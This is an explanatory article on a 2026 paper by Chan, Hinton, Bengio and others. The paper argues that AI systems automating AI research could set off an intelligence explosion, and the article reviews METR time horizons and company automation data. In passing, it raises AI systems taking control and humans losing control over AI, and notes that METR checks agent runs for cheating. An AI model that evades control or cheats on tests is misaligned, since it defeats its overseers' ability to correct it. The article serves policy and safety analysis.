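# The argument that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion: the September 2026 paper by Hinton, Bengio and others

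## The paper, its authors and its argument in outline

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, and progress speeds up dramatically as a result. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the middle of the twentieth century. On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers argued in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) that one might come soon. They conclude that AI systems doing AI research could compress years of progress into months or less, leaving governments little time to act. AI research, or AI research and development (AI R&D), means all the work of making better AI systems, including ideas, code, data, experiments, training and evaluation.

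### Publication and authors

The Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy (CASP), at the University of Cambridge, published the paper with GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The authors also posted it on the preprint server arXiv. Alan Chan of GovAI and Christoph Winter of CASP are listed first, and Sören Mindermann of CASP is listed last. The most famous authors, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, are listed in between. Hinton and Bengio shared a Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks, and Barto shared a later one for reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, the economist Anton Korinek and several specialists in AI policy are also authors. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, all of them wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper does not commit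 their employers to its views.

Some of those employers build the systems in question. The paper lists four authors who work for them: Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Korinek, who has posts at both the University of Virginia and Anthropic; and Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft. Two more authors have company roles, but the paper lists only their academic posts. Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, is also Meta's vice president of AI research, as Stan noted. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia co-founded Recursive in January 2026, according to Clune's curriculum vitae. Recursive is trying to build the feedback loop that the paper warns about. Its stated business is "recursive self-improving superintelligence", in the words of Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration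 with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026).

These ties matter more for some parts of the argument than for others. The most striking figures on how much AI research AI systems already do come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which were measuring themselves and gain commercially if people think their systems are powerful. The mathematics of the feedback loop uses published estimates that any economist can rework. The authors also recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting and outside audits for these companies, which they would be unlikely to do if their aim were publicity.

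The paper reviews evidence and proposes policies, but reports no new experiments. Its supplement contains two short calculations. The first estimates how many human researchers AI systems could match using a single company's hardware, and the second estimates how quickly progress would accelerate if AI systems did all the research. Both take their inputs from earlier studies, so the conclusions can be no more reliable than those studies.

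### Turing and Good

The paper cites two early sources. One is *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk given on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. In it Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, disputed the common claim that nobody can make a machine that thinks. He expected that thinking machines, once they existed, would soon surpass human abilities, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, he thought, people would have to expect the machines to take control. Turing did not explain why progress should accelerate. His machines improve through experience and conversation, and his argument does not depend on their designing their own successors.

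I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing during the Second World War, supplied that step. Good drafted *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) in 1963 and revised it in 1964; the volume that contains it carries a 1965 copyright, though Chan and colleagues date it 1966. The essay defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later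 writers often drop. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good left a further step implicit, which is that the process repeats. The first AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on.

Even with that step filled in, Good's argument gives a reason to expect a series of ever better machines, but no reason to expect them to arrive quickly. If each improvement is much harder to find than the one before, progress can slow even though every machine is better than its predecessor. Good forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, which was wrong, although Good was right to bet on large artificial neural networks. Good also grew more pessimistic about the outcome. The essay opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, but by 1998 Good suspected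 that "survival" should be "extinction", according to an unpublished biographical note that Barrat describes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

Chan and colleagues' argument requires only AI systems that can do AI research, whereas Good's required a machine that outdoes every person at everything. They also treat the speed of the process as a question to be answered with data, while Good treated it as obvious. Dong Jing (2026), writing in Chinese for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, reported a post of 3 October in which Hinton remarked that the idea is old but that many leading researchers have only recently come to think it could happen soon.

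### How developers make and improve an AI model

Whether AI systems could speed up AI research depends on what that research involves. Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple, connected processing units. A number called a "weight" sets the strength of each connection. The model gains its abilities through training rather than being programmed with them by hand. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network, compares its output with the desired result, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The finished model's abilities depend on its training data, the algorithms (the design of the network and the procedure for adjusting it), and how much computation the developer can pay for.

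The word "compute" covers both that amount of calculation and the hardware that performs it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers first gather and clean the data. In pre-training, they then train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which gives it a broad base of knowledge. In post-training they refine the model, for example by rewarding correct answers. Such rewards work especially well in mathematics and programming, where software can check whether an answer is right. Finally, developers combine the model with other software that lets it plan, search the web or run programs. An AI system that can pursue a task in this way with little supervision is called an "agent", and companies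 now use agents for research work.

Running a finished model also takes compute. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and it produces its answer one token at a time. Each token takes some calculation, so the number of tokens is a rough measure of how much work a model has done. Since early 2025 developers have made models a good deal more capable by letting them write out many intermediate steps before they answer, which uses more tokens. A finished model is also a file that a company can copy, so once one copy can do a job, the company can put as many copies on it as its chips will run. But the company also needs those chips for its next training run and for the many smaller experiments researchers use to find out what works.

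There are two broad ways to improve an AI system. Hardware advances provide more or better chips. Software advances get more out of a company's existing chips by improving the data, the algorithms, the code or the way the company organises its research. For example, if a researcher finds a training method that halves the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, the company can either save half its compute or use all of it to train a more capable model. A similar discovery about running models would let it run twice as many copies.

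Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because AI systems are improving rapidly at the work that produces software advances, and because those advances feed back quickly. A company can use an improved AI system for research almost at once, while new chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. Two of the paper's authors, Eth and Davidson, had already argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that once AI systems could do all the research, progress could plausibly become faster and faster through software alone, even if the stock of hardware stayed constant from then on. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes this software loop and two others, in which AI systems help to design better chips and to produce more of them. Those two would be slower to start, but they could add to an acceleration that software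 had begun.

### The argument as six premises

Chan and colleagues do not number the steps of their argument, and they hold some of them much more firmly than others. In order, the steps are these:

1. AI systems are taking over AI research. The authors assert this about the present: AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. About the future they are more careful. They describe AI systems as "on track" to automate most AI research within a few years. Full automation, the point at which AI systems can do all AI research tasks without human labour, is in their view only a possibility on that timescale, though one to take seriously.

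2. Automation would enlarge the research workforce enormously, and that workforce would build systems that enlarge it again. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI systems today, and because AI systems can be copied and run in parallel, automation could add the equivalent of millions more, as GovAI put it in a summary of the paper. The authors assert the increase on two conditions: AI systems must reach the level of expert researchers, and they must cost about as much to run as today's systems do. That the loop would then sustain itself is something they say "could" happen.

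3. Diminishing returns need not stop this loop. As a field matures, the easy discoveries run out and each further advance takes more work. The authors think that the evidence favours them here, but they warn that it rests on limited data and simplified models. If the central estimates continued to hold after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

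4. Nor need the loop stop for lack of compute or data, or because some tasks are hard to automate or some processes are slow. This is the step about which the authors claim least. They call the evidence on compute mixed, and they expect a shortage of data to hold back some domains more than others. On hard-to-automate tasks they have indirect evidence, and on slow processes, such as training runs that last for months, they have no direct evidence.

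5. The resulting acceleration would have extreme effects. The authors assert that an intelligence explosion would produce highly capable or superhuman AI systems extremely quickly. What would follow from that they present as a range of possibilities, from early medical cures to the loss of human control over AI.

6. The acceleration would outrun normal policymaking, so preparation must come first. Here the authors drop the hedges. Given an intelligence explosion, they say, progress would outpace the usual process of making policy, and governments must therefore have their measures ready in advance, including ways to see what is happening inside AI companies and to slow it down.

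The first four premises support a fairly modest conclusion. Chan and colleagues write that there is "a coherent pathway" to an intelligence explosion through software, consistent with the existing evidence. They put no probability on it, and they state that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to set one off. Some press coverage was less careful. Olson (2026) wrote in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that, according to Chan and colleagues, self-improving AI models "will" create an intelligence explosion, and reported only further down that they consider it far from certain.

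The fourth premise is probably the best one for a sceptic to attack. The possible bottlenecks are largely independent of one another, and any one of them might be enough to hold the loop back, so a critic needs to show only that one would remain. But a bottleneck might also slow the acceleration without preventing it, in which case the dispute is about whether years of progress would take months or just somewhat fewer years.

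The case for preparing can hold even if the forecast is wrong, as long as the chance of an intelligence explosion is large enough, given what is at stake, to justify the effort. Some of the proposed measures would be worth having even for a reader who doubts the third and fourth premises, because AI companies hold most of the data that could settle those premises, such as how they divide their spending between people and compute.

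## What the authors mean by an intelligence explosion

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as "a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress" in which advances that would otherwise take years happen in "months or less". They call this "a qualitative shift" because AI has recently improved fast but at a fairly steady pace.

### The parts of the definition

In an intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates, meaning the improvement of AI systems themselves. Economists who write about explosive growth usually mean growth of the whole economy. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected existing definitions, several of which use a rate of economic growth as the threshold. William Nordhaus set it at 20% a year, and Tom Davidson, later one of Chan's co-authors, at more than 30%. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence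 Explosion*, likewise discuss a "technology explosion" and an "industrial explosion" under separate headings.

Chan and colleagues treat faster science and faster growth as possible effects of an intelligence explosion. They allow that superhuman AI systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and complying with regulation all take time. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen inside a few companies while the wider economy changed little.

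AI must also cause the acceleration, but the authors do not specify how. Their definition does not mention a feedback loop, which is part of their explanation of how an explosion would happen. It also does not require full automation.

The definition is vaguest about the size of the acceleration. Fitting two years of progress into eleven months requires slightly more than doubling the pace, while fitting three years into three months requires a twelvefold increase. The authors run their calculation until the pace has risen tenfold, but they do not set that as a cut-off. The higher pace also has to last, because a month at ten times the normal pace yields ten months of progress, which is less than a year.

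Because AI systems already help with research, "otherwise" could mean today's pace or the pace people would manage alone. The authors' calculation uses today's pace, which is already exponential. It relies on an estimate that software improvements double training efficiency about every 4.5 months, with each doubling halving the compute developers need to train a system to a given ability. Progress therefore accelerates only if the doubling time gets shorter rather than staying constant.

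### Software, chips and factories

The definition covers improvements in hardware as well as software, but the authors argue only for a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which software advances are enough on their own. They chose it because AI systems are improving rapidly at this work and its results feed back much sooner than new chips do. Forethought, a research group where Davidson works, estimated the delays in 2025 for three types of explosion, along with the chance that progress would go on accelerating once AI systems did all the relevant work:

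| Type of explosion | What AI systems improve | Main delay | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and other software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% |
| AI-technology | Software and the quality of chips | Many months to produce a new stock of chips | About 75% |
| Full-stack | Software, the quality of chips and the number of chips | Years to build chip factories | About 90% |

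These percentages do not account for human obstacles such as regulation. If they are roughly right, Chan and colleagues defend the type of explosion that would start first and move fastest but is least likely to keep accelerating. Even if software alone were too weak to cause an explosion, one could still come later, once AI systems were also designing chips or robots were building the factories.

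The term "software-driven" is also somewhat idealised. This version of the idea comes from Eth and Davidson's Forethought report, which defines hardware as constant, although they expect that companies would in practice keep adding chips. Any real acceleration would therefore come from both software and hardware. Calling it software-driven implies that it would have happened on the old chips too, which nobody could observe directly. Ordinary improvements from one model to the next would be enough for an intelligence explosion if they arrived sooner and sooner, even without a sudden leap in ability.

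### Related terms

Recursive self-improvement is AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. An intelligence explosion is one possible result. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, decided not to use "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people mean different things by it. Some apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to later improvements. Others use it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or only for improvement without human involvement.

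Recursive self-improvement in the broadest sense is already happening. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes AI systems that revise their own outputs, train on data they have generated and increasingly conduct AI research. According to Cunningham, Jack Clark, one of Chan's co-authors, has distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity speeds up and the gains compound. Neither version guarantees an explosion. For example, an AI system could design its successor without help but take as long as people do.

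An intelligence explosion is a change in the speed of AI progress, so it differs from superintelligence, which is a level of ability. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, for example, describes artificial superintelligence as a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Developers might reach that level after decades of steady work, and an explosion might stall before reaching it. Chan and colleagues say the systems produced by an explosion could be superhuman in some scientific fields but not at handling physical objects. Eth and Davidson had defined an intelligence explosion more strictly in 2025, as a period of very rapid and accelerating progress that "results in significantly superhuman AI".

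Good's original notion was that machines would leave human intelligence far behind, but he set no timescale. Some more recent descriptions are more demanding. The interviewers in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) told participants that each round of improvement would be faster and better than the last, and that AI capabilities would grow "beyond our comprehension". A researcher could doubt this version and still expect the more modest event that Chan and colleagues describe, so surveys on the subject are hard to compare.

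Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the word "singularity" in 1993 for a point at which our old models of the world stop working. In mathematics, growth has a singularity if it reaches infinity in a finite time. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical case. Chan and colleagues consider infinite progress impossible, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited, so the event they warn about would not be an intelligence explosion in that sense. Ord showed in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can also be faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity.

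The most closely related concept is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Cunningham and colleagues focus their analysis on it, and their rough calculation suggests that it has not yet begun. Chan and colleagues call it necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion. It is not sufficient, because progress that sped up by only 1% a year without growth in those inputs would also qualify.

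### A rival meaning

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*), use the term for something quite different. They argue that an intelligence explosion happens when a new kind of social group becomes able to think collectively. Their earlier examples are the growth of primate groups, the invention of language, and the spread of writing, law and bureaucracy. They point out that a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy, so the system was in effect more intelligent than the scribe.

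They argue that AI extends the series through mixed teams of people and agents. They see something similar inside individual models. In an earlier study, they found that models trained to reason step by step simulate debates between several points of view, which helps them answer hard questions correctly. They say that in this sense the intelligence explosion "is already here".

This does not contradict Chan and colleagues, who say that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion. Evans and colleagues are describing a form of organisation and do not specify a rate of progress. They mainly criticise the idea of a single enormous mind that improves itself to godlike intelligence, which they worry leads to policies against a technology that may never exist. That criticism mostly does not apply to Chan and colleagues' argument, which involves millions of AI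 researchers working in parallel. But Evans and colleagues also hold that intelligence has many dimensions rather than being a single quantity. If they are right, it may be hard to say how fast AI is progressing overall, and the definition of an intelligence explosion depends on that rate.

### Hard cases

If AI systems permanently doubled the pace of AI progress, two years of advances would take one. This would be a large change, but it would not turn years into months in any ordinary sense, so it does not count as an intelligence explosion. A permanent tripling is harder to classify. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's definition, which Cunningham quotes, requires only multiple years of progress in a single year, which a tripling would achieve. Forethought declined to set a threshold and called the choice "fairly arbitrary".

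There is a tension in the paper over whether a single tenfold jump in the pace of research counts as an intelligence explosion. Suppose a company hands all its research to AI systems and the pace rises tenfold, then stays there because later, better systems do not speed up the work any further. Two years of progress would take about ten weeks. This would meet the definition, because AI would have caused the change and the compression would be more than large enough. Forethought explicitly accepts that an explosion could take this form. However, Chan and colleagues add in a note that a software-driven explosion requires self-sustaining acceleration, and here the acceleration ends when the handover does. The definition seems a better guide than the note, because a government would still have to cope with two years of progress every ten weeks even if the pace had stopped rising.

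If a company instead sped up by spending ten times as much on researchers and chips, using investors' money, that would not be an intelligence explosion, because AI would not be driving it. But the money might come from selling AI. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI systems bring in more revenue, the revenue pays for more compute, and the compute produces better AI systems. They think this is plainly happening already at individual companies. Such a speed-up could not be software-driven, since it depends on more hardware. It is unclear from the definition whether it would be "AI-driven" in the broader sense.

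Superhuman skill in mathematics and cyber operations alone would not count either, because the definition concerns how fast AI improves, not how skilled it is. It is less clear whether the definition would cover AI systems that improved at explosive speed in those fields but at the normal speed everywhere else. Cunningham and colleagues think such a "narrow" acceleration is plausible in work that is easy to check, including mathematics, programming and optimising algorithms. Chan and colleagues do not require the resulting systems to be superhuman at everything, but they also suggest that narrow progress might give society more time to respond. They do not say how many fields "AI progress" has to include.

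Finally, progress might come in a fast burst that soon stops. Cunningham and colleagues call such bursts "growth spurts" and show how one could arise. Suppose an AI system depends on two processes that each use half of its computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they cut the computing power that process needs to almost nothing, the total only halves. That doubles the system's efficiency, which at the recent rate takes 4.5 months, so the burst would not count as an intelligence explosion even if it took only a week.

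A burst would have to raise efficiency about fortyfold to deliver two years of progress at that rate. If it did so in four months and then stopped, it would still count as an intelligence explosion, because Chan and colleagues expect all such explosions to run into computational and physical limits eventually.

### Detecting the onset

Chan and colleagues concede that turning their definition into something measurable is "tricky and remains an area for future work". This appears in a note to their proposal that companies report data to help governments detect the start of an explosion. The lack of a measure matters because they want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. Officials would need to know what evidence to act on, and companies that disliked the measures could dispute any signal that nobody had agreed on beforehand.

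The authors suggest two kinds of indicator: how much of AI research AI systems do, and how fast AI is progressing. The extent of automation is easier to report, but AI systems could do all of a company's research without speeding up its progress.

Progress is hard to measure on a single scale. Software improvements can make an existing ability cheaper or create a new one, and Chan and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to weigh one against the other. Eth and Davidson give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by adapting an existing model for conversation and giving it a convenient interface. ChatGPT was far more useful than the original model, but there is no obvious way to quantify that progress.

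Whether progress looks steady can even depend on the scale used to measure it. In chess, AI systems have improved at a roughly constant rate on Elo, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, as Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, so the same systems' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Chan and colleagues' paper has a similar problem. They describe recent progress as largely steady, but they also cite METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a human expert) that an AI system can complete with a stated probability. The time horizon used to double about every seven months, and since 2024 it has doubled about every three. By that measure, progress has already accelerated considerably, though this alone does not show that AI was the cause.

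Researchers also disagree about the present pace of progress, which they would need as a baseline to judge any acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of overall algorithmic progress, including one in which efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year and another in which it grows tenfold. Efficiency would double about every six and a half months at the first rate and about every three and a half months at the second. Researchers who stuck to a single method might still notice a change, but outsiders have only uncertain figures for the compute used to train models since 2024, and the companies could supply better ones.

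Even with perfect data, the definition would give a late warning, because years' worth of progress has to happen before anyone can observe that it took only months. The paper's own scenario begins with full automation and assumes no bottlenecks. The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes about 76% as long as the one before. On these figures, a government that decided to act once it had seen two years' worth of progress within twelve months, a looser test than the definition implies, would have to wait about 15 months. By then the pace of progress would be about five times today's, and it would reach ten times today's roughly two months later.

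## How much of AI research AI systems already do

Chan and colleagues' first premise, that AI systems are taking over AI research, is the easiest of the six to test because much of it is about the present. Some of the evidence comes from AI companies' counts of how much of their own work AI systems do, and the rest comes from tests in which researchers give AI systems tasks and grade the results. AI systems have improved quickly on almost every measure, but the share of research they seem able to do varies greatly from one measure to another.

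### What the companies count

Chan and colleagues rely most on two figures from Anthropic. AI systems' share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI systems completed autonomously, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Jack Clark, one of the paper's authors, co-wrote the Anthropic report that contains the code figure.

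The 80% figure can be very high even when people do most of the thinking, because it includes code that AI wrote after a researcher specified the change in detail and then corrected the result repeatedly. The 26% figure excludes work that needed such close guidance, so it is a better measure of automation, though it depends on Anthropic's own judgment of what counts as "high-level" supervision. Its 26-fold rise in five months cannot continue for long, because the share can only about quadruple again before it reaches 100%, and the remaining work is probably harder.

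In its report *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI calculated that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agent work had totalled less than human work. OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by type of work, using a scheme from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. People still set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

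OpenAI used another AI system to estimate how long each task that researchers gave the agents would take a person, and whether the agent had completed it. OpenAI excluded cases with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed.

On 18 November, OpenAI published newer figures in a second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026), this time on how often agents completed tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, they succeeded 35% of the time, up from 13%. Agents therefore did better in October than they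 had in March on tasks half as long.

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the figures do not isolate improvements in the models. If researchers learned which tasks suit agents, success would rise even with the same models, but if they delegated harder work, the figures would understate the improvement.

Success also varied widely with the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running and serving models. A research project usually needs many types of work, one after another. If a project consisted of three tasks of two to four hours each, and agents had a 46% chance of succeeding at each task regardless of how the others went, they would complete the whole project without help about one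 time in ten.

Outsiders can check little of this. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### METR's time horizons

METR's own tests avoid the problem of researchers changing what they delegate, because every model attempts tasks from the same set. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the version in use until November 2026, which had more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on experts' estimates instead. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, software scores the results, and human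 reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is called the 50% time horizon. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

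A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long an agent can work. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and an agent's success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

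METR's human testers also lack the background knowledge that employees have of their own projects. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, though an experienced employee might do it faster. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that software can check, whereas much real work is messier. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

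By early 2026 the best models were reaching the limits of the test. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few very long tasks and the model succeeded on most of the shorter ones. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

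METR responded to this problem in November with a larger set of tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original set, and others are more open-ended. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon has kept doubling about every 3.6 months.

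METR's original method for estimating time horizons treats the human times as exact and ignores failed human attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler dropped both assumptions, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. So the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

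METR's curve assumes that multiplying task length by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI system. The second reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), tested this assumption with results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, although it rose steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models improving at a constant rate would have appeared to leap forward as they passed through this range. Today's leading models are well beyond it, so it cannot explain their recent gains, but the finding is a reason for caution about extending the trend to tasks much longer than any METR has tested.

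### Months-long projects by mid-2028

Chan and colleagues tentatively project that if the horizon continues to double about every three months, by mid-2028 AI systems will be able to complete tasks that take a human expert several months. Many AI research projects take about that long. They do not say which model they start from or how reliable the systems would have to be.

The date can be reconstructed from a starting horizon and a doubling time. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, which is about 42 times the horizon of Opus 4.6, the model METR added to its results in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours. A 42-fold increase takes about 5.4 doublings, or 16 months at three months each. The table gives the result for two starting points and two doubling times, the slower of which is the rate METR originally measured, about seven months.

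| Starting point | Horizon | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 3 months | Date if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.4 | June 2027 | April 2029 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 40 hours | 3.6 | August 2027 | October 2028 |

On the faster trend, models would be able to complete three-month tasks about a year earlier than Chan and colleagues suggest. Their later date leaves some time for models to become more reliable. If models' 80% horizons were a fifth as long as their 50% horizons, for example, they would need another 2.3 doublings, or seven months, to complete three-month tasks four times out of five. If the trend is projected from GPT-6 Astra, they would reach that point in about March 2028.

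The new measurements have also made the forecast less sensitive to the doubling time. Lengthening the doubling time to seven months delays the date by almost two years if the forecast starts from Opus 4.6, but by only 14 months if it starts from GPT-6 Astra. Even at the slower rate, GPT-6 Astra's horizon of one working week would grow to about eight weeks by mid-2028. An error in the starting horizon matters even less, since overestimating it by a factor of two delays the date by only one doubling time.

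Whether success on METR's tasks carries over to real research matters much more. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies with METR-style horizons estimated from the same models' scores on other benchmarks. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's November figures suggest a gap at 50% success too. If agents succeed on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of longer ones, their success rate probably falls below 50% at around two hours, compared with about a working week on METR's tasks.

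METR's tasks have precise instructions, while a researcher's request to an agent at OpenAI may be vague. OpenAI also counts an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in. But vague requests are a normal part of research, so Naam's comparison is a serious problem for anyone who reads METR's horizons as the length of research project an AI system could take over.

The gap's effect on the forecast depends on whether it is growing. A constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecast by five doublings, which take 15 months at the faster rate and almost three years at the slower one. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. If this continued, the delay would keep getting longer. At lower success rates, however, the comparison between March and October shows that OpenAI's agents have been improving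 faster than METR's original seven-month trend. Agents may be learning to complete long tasks some of the time faster than they are learning to complete them dependably, which they would need to do before a company could leave them alone for months.

### Tests on research itself

Chan and colleagues cite several tests that are closer to research than METR's software tasks are. One is PostTrainBench, which tests whether AI agents can refine a model in post-training. They include it in their evidence that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. In 2023, AI systems could do only tasks that took people seconds.

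In another test, an automated researcher worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the AI safety problem of how a weaker supervisor, such as a person or a small model, can train a stronger model well. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems autonomously produced better solutions than human experts. In some situations, AI systems have also predicted more accurately than experts which research ideas would work and which next steps were worth taking. Choosing what to try is part of the judgement that people usually expect to remain human for longest, but it is easier to choose between ideas already written down than to think of a good one.

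The most complete demonstration is a system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review. Its developers, who include Chan's co-author Jeff Clune, described it in *Nature* in March 2026. A workshop at a leading machine-learning conference accepted the system's paper, though Chan and colleagues concede that workshops can have somewhat lower standards than the main conference. They call the system "an early proof of concept". It shows that AI systems can connect all the stages of a project, but one accepted paper doesn't show how often they can do so or whether the result was valuable.

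AI systems have done worse when judged by the people who would use their work. In November 2026, Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that top its index of AI capabilities. Epoch studies AI rather than building AI models, but its work requires similar analysis and judgement.

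Programming has the same problem on a smaller scale. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, AI systems try to fix real software faults, and automated tests check whether the fixes work. Parker Whitfill and colleagues found that many fixes that pass would not be accepted into the software. Chan and colleagues cite this as evidence that success on benchmarks may not make anyone more productive. The finding is also relevant to Anthropic's figure for AI-written code, though less directly, because that figure counts only code the company approved.

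METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement, and models did poorly on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its own researchers scored them and found none useful. Designing evaluations is ordinary work at an AI company, so the models failed at a part of AI research. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative tests and was not surprised by the models' poor results.

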